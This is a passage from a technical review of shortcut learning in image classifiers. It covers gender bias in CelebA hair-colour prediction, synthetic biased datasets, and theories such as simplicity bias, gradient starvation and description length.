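Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression sacrifices accuracy on rare groups to preserve overall accuracy. They emphasise that the false positive rate rose by 49.5% for men but 6.3% for women, and link this to the rarity of blond men. However, a false positive among men is a non-blond man whom the network classifies as blond, and non-blond men are common, at 41% of the training set. The 49.5% increase is also relative, and amounts to less than half a percentage point.

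Pruning raised the error rate by about 5 points on blond men and almost 8 points on blond women, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 44 points to 41. Nearly three-quarters of the extra errors were on blond women. These figures suggest that pruning mainly hurt recognition of the rarer hair class. The evidence on age fits the paper's conclusion better. The error rate rose from 5.2% to 6.2% for people labelled young and from 5.7% to 7.8% for everyone else, who are the minority in CelebA.

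Iofinova and colleagues returned to the question in 2023, also with ResNet-18. They removed the smallest weights across the whole network instead of layer by layer, and gave each single-attribute network four passes to recover after pruning, compared with fewer than two in the earlier study. Pruning had very little effect on bias amplification for gender in networks that predicted a single attribute, such as blond hair. In networks that predicted all forty attributes, bias amplification rose slightly between 90% and 95% pruning and faster beyond that.

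The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because error rates can change in ways that bias amplification does not capture. Iofinova and colleagues measured bias amplification against the true labels in the test set. The same calculation using the error rates of Hooker and colleagues gives 1.4 points before pruning and zero afterwards, even though errors rose in every group.

Part of the damage may occur because pruned networks predict the rarer label less often. Based on the error rates reported by Hooker and colleagues, their networks called about 2,546 test pictures blond before pruning and about 2,407 afterwards. The test set has 2,660 pictures labelled blond. Iofinova and colleagues saw a similar shift in their forty-attribute networks. Adjusting the threshold for each attribute to correct this shift removed almost all the bias amplification in networks with up to 90% of their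 weights pruned.

Pictures whose predicted label changes when a network is compressed also tend to be hard to classify. Hooker and colleagues' uncompressed networks classified only half of them correctly. *Compress and Compare* (2024), which presents a tool for inspecting compressed models, found that many such pictures show silver hair or hair under a hat. Its compressed hair-colour networks had average accuracies between 87.4%, which is barely better than labelling every picture "not blond", and 94.4%.

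*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a study of speech models, still calls the effect of compression on bias an open question, with results that vary by method, field and demographic group.

### Possible causes of the gap

The rarity of the "blond" label may explain part of the low accuracy on blond men, since networks also misclassify about a fifth of blond women. But in the results from Hooker and colleagues, accuracy is 44 points lower on blond men than on blond women, and this gap needs another explanation. It is an average over ten networks and is far too large to be sampling error.

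Reliance on gender would produce such a gap, but so would men's hair being harder to see or less accurately labelled. Confusing blond hair with grey could also contribute, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because the networks missed 60% of the blond men labelled young, compared with 67% of the other blond men.

The unaltered dataset cannot separate these explanations, and blond men are also far rarer in training than blond women. A more direct test is to change how often men are blond in the training data and measure whether accuracy changes on the same test pictures.

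## Experiments with artificially set correlations

To separate errors caused by reliance on a bias attribute from other errors, researchers build datasets in which they control how often two attributes occur together and how easy each is to recognise. They can then train the same network with and without the correlation and test both versions on the same balanced images.

Nam and colleagues give each value of the target attribute one usual partner, such as red for the digit 2. If there are k possible values of the bias attribute, the chance of bias value b in an image with target value t is

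P(b | t) = p if b is the usual partner of t, and (1 − p)/(k − 1) otherwise

At p = 1/k the two attributes are unrelated, and at p = 1 each fixes the other.

### The datasets

| Dataset | Target | Bias attribute | Aligned share in training | What it varies that CelebA cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digit | Colour | 95–99.5% | Strength of the correlation, noise in the colour |
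| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of image damage | 95–99.5% | Strength of the correlation, severity of the damage |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 95% | Background, independently of the bird |
| BAR | Action | Setting | All typical pictures | Everyday scenes instead of faces |
| bFFHQ | Age | Gender | Nearly all | A near-total link with gender |
| UrbanCars | Type of car | Background and nearby object | 95% for each | Two shortcuts at once |
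| Biased MNIST | Handwritten digit | Seven cues | Usually 70% for each | Number and strength of shortcuts |
| SpuCoSun | Type of place | Added object | 98.5% | How quickly networks learn the shortcut |
| SpuCoAnimals | Type of animal | Background | About 95% | More classes and groups |

For Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues drew ten colours at random, one for each digit, and added an adjustable amount of noise to them. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, point out that other papers use the same name for a two-class task that separates digits 0–4 from 5–9, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Corrupted CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of animals and vehicles with added damage. One version uses effects such as snow, fog and pixelation, and the other mainly noise and blur.

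Pasting objects onto chosen backgrounds gives similar control over more realistic scenes, but the rare groups can become very small. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) lists 4,795 training images for Waterbirds, 23.2% of which show waterbirds. If 5% of those have a land background, the rarest group has only about 56 images.

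*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset made by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. Sedans and hatchbacks usually appear in a city scene with an object such as a stop sign, while trucks and vans usually appear in the country with one such as a cow. The background and the second object both match the type of car in 90.25% of the training pictures, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 pictures.

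Biased MNIST, by Shrestha and colleagues, places a digit in a three-by-three grid. The seven cues are the digit's colour and position, the background colour, the shapes in the other cells and their colour, and a texture and its colour. Each cue alone is fairly weak, but if they vary independently, a rule that ignored the digit's shape and took a vote among the cues would be right on about 98% of the training images. The same rule would score 10% on the balanced test set, where an ordinary network scored 42.0%.

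BAR and bFFHQ contain selected photographs instead of altered ones. In BAR, Nam and colleagues' set of action photographs, all the training pictures show the typical setting, so the dataset offers only one correlation strength. In bFFHQ, most of the young faces are women and most of the older faces are men. Joshi and colleagues criticise both datasets for leaving some groups out of the validation set, which is needed to choose the settings for many remedies.

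### Swapping the target and the bias attribute

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the digit as well as the digit predicts colour. If only the strength of the correlation mattered, it would reduce accuracy equally whether networks were trained to recognise digits or colours. Nam and colleagues tested this by training networks on both tasks, with digits in their usual colours in 99% of the training images. They also trained networks on data without the correlation. All scores below are for balanced test images.

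| Target | Bias attribute | Trained without the correlation | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 96.41% | 50.34% |
| Colour | Digit | 100.00% | 99.97% |
| Object | Damage, first version | 80.00% | 22.72% |
| Damage, first version | Object | 99.62% | 98.34% |
| Object | Damage, second version | 79.65% | 21.07% |
| Damage, second version | Object | 99.80% | 98.64% |

The correlation nearly halved accuracy on digits but barely affected accuracy on colours. Nam and colleagues conclude that a correlation does harm only when the bias attribute is easier to learn than the target. They call such a bias *malignant*, and a harmless one *benign*.

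Networks trained without the correlation recognised colour and image damage more accurately than digits and objects. This measure of which attribute is easier does not depend on which one a network used when the two were correlated, so the explanation is not circular. However, the two attributes in each pair differ greatly in difficulty, so the experiment does not show what happens when they are closer.

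Nam and colleagues also varied the difficulty. More severe damage to the images in the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on objects from 35.4% to 22.7%. But severe damage is easier to recognise and also more likely to hide the object, so either effect could explain the drop. In Colored MNIST, accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 51.0% across a tenfold change in colour noise, perhaps because the colours remained easy to tell apart.

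### What networks fit first

The order in which a network fits the training images also depends on which attribute is easier to learn. When the bias was malignant, Nam and colleagues found that the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell almost to zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only after the network had nearly fitted the aligned examples. When the target and bias attributes were swapped, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

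The early rise occurs because the network starts to give the wrong digit a high probability. Before training, it gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1, so the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Suppose it then learns that red usually means 2, and gives a red 7 only a 0.001 probability of being a 7. The loss on that image rises to about 6.9, even though the average loss falls.

The loss on the red 7 starts to fall once the network also learns something about shape. Nam and colleagues compare this to training with some incorrect labels, where networks learn common patterns before they memorise the exceptions. Their remedy, Learning from Failure, uses this delay to identify conflicting examples.

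The CelebA results from Sagawa and colleagues fit this pattern, because test accuracy on blond men was lower after one pass through the training data than after fifty. They are weaker evidence, though, because networks might learn the rare "blond" label late even if it had no link to gender.

### Stronger correlations

Nam and colleagues also varied the share of bias-aligned training examples while keeping the total number of images fixed.

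| Aligned share | Conflicting digits in training | Accuracy, Colored MNIST | Accuracy, Corrupted CIFAR-10 (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,000 | 77.63% | 45.24% |
| 98% | 1,200 | 62.29% | 30.21% |
| 99% | 600 | 50.34% | 22.72% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 35.34% | 17.93% |

Accuracy fell at every step, and on conflicting digits alone it dropped from 75.17% to 28.15%. Even with 3,000 conflicting digits in training, balanced accuracy was 19 points lower than without the correlation.

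These figures combine two effects. A higher aligned share makes colour a better clue, but it also leaves fewer conflicting digits to learn the shapes from. Separating the effects would require changing the share while keeping the number of conflicting examples constant. CelebA has 1,387 blond men in its training set, more than the number of conflicting digits at 98%, but its correlation is far weaker than any in the table.

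In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on real faces. They selected CelebA pictures so that the label Smiling predicted the label Attractive to a chosen degree, then trained ResNet-18 to predict Attractive. As Smiling became more predictive, accuracy rose on faces where the two labels agreed and fell where they disagreed. Both changes were much larger than they would be for a statistically optimal classifier, so the correlation alone did not explain them. The same happened with birds and backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset.

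### Choosing between equally predictive cues

Another way to compare cues is to make them equally predictive and see which one a network uses. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images in which several attributes always changed together. For example, class 1 might contain only small red squares, class 2 only medium-sized blue circles and class 3 only large green triangles. Size, colour and shape would each predict the class perfectly. The test images combined the attributes in new ways, such as a small blue triangle. A network relying on size would predict class 1 for that image, one relying on colour would predict class 2, and one relying on shape would predict class 3.

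They tried this with three types of network on drawings of simple shapes: a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer. All three relied mainly on colour. The fully connected network and the vision transformer used it almost exclusively, while the ResNet-20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation.

To measure difficulty independently of the networks' preferences, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn each attribute almost perfectly on the training set. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 weights could not learn orientation. This ranking closely matches the networks' order of preference.

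On UTKFace, a set of more than 33,000 face photographs with labels for age, gender and ethnicity, all three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These preferences were weaker than those for the shapes. When the researchers left ethnicity out of the correlated attributes, the networks relied most on gender. This order helps explain why bFFHQ is a demanding test, since networks must recognise age when gender is the easier clue.

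The ranking may depend on how the researchers divided each attribute into two classes, which meant choosing two of five ethnicities and splitting age into two bands. They did not estimate the difficulty of the face attributes as they had for the shapes. No single attribute accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on faces with the usual combination, and Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign of a further, unlabelled cue. A combination of the three attributes could also explain it, since a majority vote among them would classify every such face correctly but agree with each attribute on only 75% of faces in a balanced set.

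#### Predictivity and availability

A network can depend more on the less reliable of two cues. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a cue's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily the network can extract it from the input. They measured a network's reliance on the more available cue and subtracted the reliance of an optimal classifier, so a positive result meant the network used the cue more than its predictivity justified.

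In one experiment with artificial numerical data, the main cue predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large. The networks relied too much on the shortcut, and deeper networks relied on it more. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, were relatively unbiased.

The researchers found the same preference in images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was the better clue. In Waterbirds, networks were more accurate on birds in unusual places when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

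### Several shortcuts at once

Most of these experiments have one bias attribute, but photographs usually contain several possible shortcuts. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy dropped when the background, the nearby object or both were unusual for the type of car. They compared ordinary training with group DRO that used labels for one or both shortcuts.

| Training | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
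|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With ordinary training, one unusual cue lowered accuracy somewhat, but two together lowered it by far more than the two single drops combined. Using labels for only one shortcut made networks depend more on the other. Li and colleagues compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

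An ordinary network also came to rely on the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the training data, its answers on balanced images matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. A remedy that checks for bias at only one point in training may therefore detect only one of the shortcuts.

In April 2025, *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts in transformer networks, still called their interaction unknown. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives a rule for a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength s, and the model classifies an image correctly when

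s(target) + Σ s(shortcuts that point to the right class) − Σ s(shortcuts that point to the wrong class) > 0

Suppose the type of car has a strength of 1.5, and the background and the object each have a strength of 2. If only the object is misleading, the total is 1.5 + 2 − 2 = 1.5, and the answer is correct. If the model then stops using the background, which had been cancelling out the misleading object, the total falls to −0.5 and the answer is wrong. If both cues are misleading, removing the background raises the total from −2.5 to −0.5. The worst case therefore improves, even though another group gets worse.

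Alavi tested the rule on pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on test images with the same correlations, but 0% on the worst group. Randomising all four shortcuts in training raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. When Alavi randomised one helpful shortcut while another remained misleading, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

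The effect was smaller in a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as the second shortcut. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and reached 98.2% when the watermark was also randomised.

The same could happen with gender in CelebA, because the Male label is correlated with makeup, jewellery, beards and neckties. Removing one of these cues could make a network more dependent on the others.

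### Shortcuts that networks learn slowly

Networks learn cues such as colours and image damage very quickly. Joshi and colleagues made two versions of SpuCoSun to test slower cues. In the fast version, each type of place is paired with one kind of object, so recreational scenes usually contain a golf ball. In the slow version, the object in those scenes can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball. The images are otherwise identical, and networks still learn both cues faster than the type of place.

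Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 29.3% with the slow shortcut and 21.9% with the fast one. The slower shortcut did less harm, but the network still misclassified most pictures in the worst group.

The slow shortcut was harder for some remedies that use a network's early behaviour to guess which examples belong to the rare groups. The best-known of these, Just Train Twice, fell from 63.5% with the fast shortcut to 55.8% with the slow one. A second method fell from 66.3% to 62.2%, while a third rose from 64.4% to 65.9%. Joshi and colleagues explain that a network learning a slow shortcut already makes some use of the correct attribute early on, so its early mistakes are a less reliable guide to which examples conflict with the bias.

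### How far the results apply to gender

Gender is more complicated than a tint or a pasted background because no single visual cue for it appears in every image, so it may be closer to the slowly learned shortcut in SpuCoSun than to the colours in Colored MNIST.

The artificial correlations are also much stronger than the one in the hair-colour task. In Colored MNIST with 99% aligned examples, a model can classify 99% of the training images correctly from colour alone. In CelebA, gender helps a model predict hair colour only in combination with the hair itself, and most of these experiments do not test that case.

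However, networks also learn shortcuts from correlations that nobody planted. Li and colleagues found that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, carry a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to all the validation pictures, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark may have hidden part of some objects, but it also raised the average probability the model assigned to "carton" from 0.07% to more than 7%.

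The size of the effect depends on the training procedure even when researchers control the images. For ordinary training on UrbanCars, Alavi reports worst-group accuracy of 20.0%, and Joshi and colleagues report 56.8%. Alavi used the network from the final training pass, whereas Joshi and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

It is also unclear whether gender is easier to learn than hair colour. Colour was the easy attribute in both Colored MNIST and the drawings of shapes. If hair colour were easier than gender, the swap experiment suggests the correlation should do little harm. But a hair-colour network has to find the hair, allow for the lighting and separate blond from light brown, while signs of gender may cover more of the picture. Nam and colleagues did not try the swap on CelebA, which would mean training a network to predict the Male label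 with blond hair as the bias attribute.

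## Theory of why the attribute is learned first

A network might use gender to predict hair colour for two separate reasons. First, gender carries information about the label, so even an ideal classifier would use it to minimise the average loss. Second, training may favour some cues over others, regardless of how informative they are.

### The statistical incentive

In CelebA's training set, the odds that a woman is blond are 22,880 to 71,629, or 0.32. For a man they are 1,387 to 66,874, or 0.021. Let r be how many times likelier the visible hair is to appear on someone labelled blond than on someone who is not. By Bayes' rule,

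odds of "blond" given the picture = odds for that gender × r

Suppose the hair is ambiguous and r is 5. The odds become 1.6 for a woman and 0.10 for a man, so the best estimates are 62% and 9%. A classifier that ignored gender would start from odds of 0.175 and estimate 47% for both. (As before, this assumes that hair of each colour looks the same on men and women.)

| Evidence from the hair (r) | Ignoring gender | Woman | Man |
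|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 15% | 24% | 2% |
| 5 | 47% | 62% | 9% |
| 20 | 78% | 86% | 29% |
| 100 | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99.7% | 95% |

When r is 5, a classifier that ignores gender predicts "not blond" for all of these ambiguous pictures and is right about 53% of the time. One that uses gender predicts "blond" for the women and "not blond" for the men, and is right about 70% of the time. It misclassifies every blond man, but blond men make up less than 3% of the ambiguous pictures.

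The incentive to use gender disappears only if the hair settles every case.

### How much of the gap the incentive could explain

A rough calculation suggests that this incentive is large enough to produce most of the gap between blond women and blond men. The calculation assumes that a network reduces the hair in each picture to a score, and that the scores in each hair class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, regardless of gender. Under these assumptions, the accuracies that Hooker and colleagues measured, 95.9% on non-blond women and 80.9% on blond women, would put the average scores of the two classes 2.6 standard deviations apart. The table shows the results of choosing the thresholds that make the fewest errors on the training set, next to their measured accuracies on the test set.

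| Classifier | Blond women | Blond men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold, ignoring gender | 74% | 74% | 94.0% |
| Best thresholds, using gender | 81% | 43% | 94.9% |
| Measured networks | 80.9% | 37.4% | 94.7% |

Using gender raises average accuracy by about 1 point and lowers accuracy on blond men by 31 points. The accuracy gap between blond women and blond men is 38 points in the calculation and 44 in the measurements. A learner with no special preference for gender could therefore produce most of the observed gap by minimising its average error.

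The fit is not exact, as the networks also labelled 0.9% of non-blond men as blond, compared with 0.3% in the calculation. The extra errors of both kinds suggest that men's hair is harder to classify or less consistently labelled, so the calculation shows only that the incentive is large enough.

### Simplicity bias

The statistical incentive cannot explain the results on coloured digits, because a digit's shape leaves almost no doubt about the answer. Nam and colleagues still found that a correlation with colour nearly halved accuracy. Researchers usually attribute such results to *simplicity bias*. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the tendency of learning algorithms to find solutions that encode simple functions. Researchers have not agreed on a measure of simplicity, and each theory below uses its own.

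Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition under which a network initially learns the shortcut faster than the target attribute. They consider an extremely wide network, in which each weight barely changes during training. In this *neural tangent kernel* regime, training on one picture changes the output for another by an amount that depends on a fixed measure of their similarity. They also assume that separate parts of the network process the two attributes and that the network adds the outputs of these parts.

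Let β_c be the strength of the core signal, such as the shape of a digit, and β_s the strength of the spurious one. Let α be the share of bias-aligned examples. At the start of training, the two parts of the output grow at these speeds:

core: β_c / 2

spurious: β_s(2α − 1) / 2

The factor 2α − 1 arises because aligned examples strengthen the shortcut while conflicting examples weaken it, leaving a net effect of α − (1 − α). The model learns the spurious signal first if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

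Suppose the spurious signal has a strength of 2 and the core signal a strength of 1. The last two columns show how fast the *margin* (the output in favour of the correct answer) grows.

| Aligned share | Core speed | Spurious speed | Margin, aligned examples | Margin, conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.9 | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

When 95% of examples are aligned, the network starts to get the conflicting ones wrong, and their loss rises above its starting value of ln 2, or about 0.69. When 70% are aligned, the network improves on both kinds, though nine times faster on the aligned ones. The loss on conflicting examples switches from falling to rising when the aligned share passes 75%. This rise reproduces the one Nam and colleagues observed early in training.

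Because 2α − 1 is never more than 1, a shortcut can be learned first only if its signal is stronger than the core signal. This agrees with the swap experiment, in which digits did no harm as a shortcut for colours. But Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave "strength" undefined, so applying the condition to real photographs requires a separate measure of strength.

#### Applying the condition to CelebA

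The rule "women are blond and men are not" is correct on 55.1% of CelebA's training pictures, so 2α − 1 is only 0.10. Gender would need to be about ten times as strong a signal as hair colour for a model to learn it first.

That figure is probably too high, because a network can quickly learn that most pictures are not blond. Once its output matches this base rate, the relevant factor is the share of women among blond pictures minus their share among the others, or 0.943 − 0.517 = 0.43. Gender would then need to be about 2.3 times as strong as hair. None of the studies discussed here measured these strengths, but the requirement is much stricter than in Colored MNIST with 99% aligned examples, where the factor is roughly 1.

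#### A lead that does not last

A cue that a network learns first may not dominate at the end. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, solved a model in which a linear classifier learns from two clusters of points. Which cluster a point belongs to is a good but imperfect clue to its label. If v measures the separation of the clusters, Δ the spread within them and η the learning rate, then the classifier learns the two cues over times of about

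shortcut: 1 / (η(v + Δ))

true rule: 1 / (ηΔ)

In the example, v is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the classifier learns the shortcut about 160 times faster than the true rule. The shortcut classifies 90% of the points correctly. The classifier first aligns almost perfectly with the shortcut, then gradually shifts until it aligns almost perfectly with the true rule.

When the clusters also differ in size and spread, the group with the lower loss can change twice during training. Jain and colleagues found similar reversals in small networks trained on altered digits. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) likewise reports that a network trained on coloured digits learns colour quickly and that the digit becomes dominant only later.

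To explain lasting reliance on a shortcut, a theory also has to show why learning it first would hold back the correct attribute.

### A proof for a two-layer network

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that a small nonlinear network can learn a spurious feature first. Earlier proofs mostly simplified the network or changed the training procedure. Their proof covers standard training of both layers together, with a new batch of examples at each step.

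#### The task

Each example is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). The network has to combine the two numbers to predict the label, because whatever the value of either one alone, the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and has the opposite sign in the remaining fraction λ, the minority group. The other d − 3 numbers are random noise.

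The network has one layer of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by that neuron's output weight and averages these values.

#### The phases of training

1. **Alignment.** In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight. A shortcut value of +1 then pushes the network's answer towards +1.
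2. **Rapid growth.** The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. By the end of this phase, the network's answer matches the shortcut on almost all examples.
3. **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training. The shortcut weights grow more slowly, but the weights for the XOR rule barely grow at all.

The shortcut wins the second phase because it has a head start. If θ is the initial size of the weights, the growth per step is roughly

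shortcut: η × (current weight + θ)

XOR rule: at most η × (current weight + θ/√d)

The second line leaves out logarithmic factors. Both weights grow in proportion to their current size, but the extra term for XOR is smaller by a factor of √d, which is 100 for 10,000 inputs. The shortcut is useful from the first step, whereas a weight on one XOR input helps only in combination with a weight on the other.

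In the third phase, the network is already confident on the majority group. If m is its average margin there, the shortcut weight w changes per step by about

η × w × (1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−m)))

Growth slows as m rises. The main term in the growth of the XOR weights also contains a factor of e^(−m), so confidence gained from the shortcut slows learning of the correct rule.

#### The theorem and its main assumption

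After about (log d)/η steps, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group as the number of inputs grows. Without the shortcut, the network could learn XOR in that many steps, so the shortcut causes the failure.

The proof assumes that the minority share λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, so it tends to zero as the number of inputs d grows. Only the third phase needs this assumption. The shortcut weight stops growing when its average margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for a minority of 10% and 4.6 for a minority of 1%. As λ tends to zero, this limit keeps rising and the suppression continues.

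With a constant minority share, the outcome can differ. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a network with 100 inputs and ten neurons. When the minority was large enough, the shortcut weights grew past their limit and then shrank. This weakened the suppression, and several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. In simulations with fifty neurons and a larger minority, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. It still retained the shortcut, with some neurons specialising in XOR and others in the shortcut.

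They have no full proof for this case, but they do solve a simplified version with a single neuron. If the XOR weight starts at a small value w₀, it overtakes the shortcut weight after a time of about

ln(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If w₀ is 0.01, the time is about 13 for a minority of 10% and 59 for a minority of 1%. In this simplified model, the network therefore learns the correct rule later when the minority is smaller, but it still learns it.

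#### Differences from CelebA

CelebA differs from this model in three ways. If the shortcut is "women are blond and men are not", 45% of the images contradict it, so the minority share is far from vanishing. Of the two groups that contradict it, non-blond women and blond men, only blond men are rare. The networks in the CelebA experiments also train on the same pictures many times, whereas the proof uses new examples at every step.

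The most important difference is that the proof assumes that the shortcut is simpler than the correct rule, whereas it is unclear whether gender is simpler than hair colour, especially for a pretrained network, which may already have useful features for both. The theorem would explain reliance on gender only if gender were the simpler attribute for that network.

### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar suppression more generally. An example affects the weights only to the extent that the network's prediction for it is still uncertain or wrong. Once a shortcut lets the network classify most examples correctly and confidently, those examples contribute little to learning anything else.

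Suppose 990 of 1,000 pictures are bias-aligned. The influence of each picture on the output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. At the start p is 0.5, so the pictures together exert a pull of 500 towards the correct attribute. The network then learns the shortcut and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on aligned pictures and 0.01 on conflicting ones. The total pull falls to

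990 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.99 ≈ 20

Half of what remains comes from ten pictures. The correct attribute still appears in all 1,000 pictures, but the network now learns it about 25 times more slowly.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate the effect with two classes of points on a plane. When a vertical line could not separate the classes, a network with 500 neurons learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly so that a vertical line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, other network designs and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not bring back the curved boundary.

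"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. It proves that this happens in a linearised network with two features of unequal strength that occur together in some examples. The effect is greatest when the strengths are very different.

#### Evidence from a remedy

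If overconfidence causes starvation, limiting it should help. Pezeshki and colleagues propose *spectral decoupling*, which adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖ŷ‖², on the size of the network's outputs ŷ, where λ sets the penalty's strength. With this penalty, confident examples continue to influence the weights.

The penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on a two-class version of coloured digits in which the usual colours were mostly reversed at test time. With or without the penalty, the network learned colour, and it scored 9.4% in both cases when the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colours. But the network trained with the penalty was less confident about colour, so the shape of the digit could outweigh it. This fits the theory well, although the researchers chose the settings using the test data, as was usual for that benchmark.

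On the CelebA hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. This is weaker evidence for starvation, because some of the improvement may come from correcting for the rarity of blond hair. For CelebA the researchers used a different penalty, (λ/2)‖ŷ − γ‖², and tuned λ and γ separately for the blond and non-blond classes. Since γ sets a target for the outputs, using different targets for the two classes can make the network more likely to predict "blond".

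#### Partial starvation in CelebA

Learning gender cannot completely stop a network from learning hair colour in CelebA, because gender does not separate blond women from other women. The network has to learn something about hair to tell them apart.

It could still leave the network with little information about men's hair. Suppose a network has learned only the overall rate of blond hair, so it gives every picture a 14.9% chance of "blond". By the same measure of pull as above, the men contribute about 11,150 in total. If the network then learns separate rates for women and men, it gives every man a 2% chance, and the men's pull drops by three-quarters, to about 2,700. The women's pull is about 34,700, so women would then supply 93% of the pull towards learning hair colour.

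This would do little harm if blond hair looked the same on everyone. If it looks different on men, for example because it is shorter, the network gets little training on that difference. Gradient starvation and the difficulty of recognising blond hair on men would then reinforce each other.

### The description-length account

Marty and colleagues treat learning as data compression. To send someone the labels for a set of pictures they already have, you could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the corrections it needs. A more complicated rule is longer but needs fewer corrections. According to the *minimum description length* principle, the best rule is the one that gives the shortest message overall.

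For N examples, the part of the cost that depends on the choice of rule is

L + N × D

where L is the length of the rule in bits and D is the average number of bits it wastes per example compared with the best possible predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits per example, while the correct rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.02.

| Examples | Shortcut | Correct rule |
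|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 bits | 1,020 bits |
| 5,000 | 1,100 bits | 1,100 bits |
| 10,000 | 2,100 bits | 1,200 bits |

The correct rule takes over after 5,000 examples. In general, the crossover point is the difference between the two rules' lengths divided by the difference in their waste per example, here 900/0.18. More data therefore helps when the shortcut is simpler than the correct rule but predicts less well.

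The opposite can happen when a misleading cue is complicated but highly predictive. A network trained on little data may rely on a simple, reliable rule, and start using the misleading cue only once it has enough data to justify the extra complexity.

#### Tests with digits

Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on small images of digits, which a network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. To estimate the length of each rule, they trained networks on data in which only one cue predicted the label, and added up the extra loss before the network had mastered the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Because they made these measurements on separate datasets, they could predict which cue a network would use when several were present.

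In one test, colour matched the label 75% of the time and shape matched it every time. Networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In the other test, shape matched the label 85% of the time. A more accurate rule combined colour with a watermark that showed which colour went with which label, but to use it a network had to learn 100 different watermarks. Networks used shape when they had a moderate amount of data and the watermark rule when they had much more.

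Across many versions of these tests, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The switches were more gradual than the theory predicts, because real networks can use two cues at once. The tests covered only small, simple networks, and the theory compares rules that use separate cues.

#### Predictions for CelebA

CelebA looks more like the watermark test than the colour test. Gender is useful only in addition to hair, and a rule that combines the two is longer but more accurate than one that uses hair alone. The theory would therefore predict that a network uses hair first and adds gender when it has enough data.

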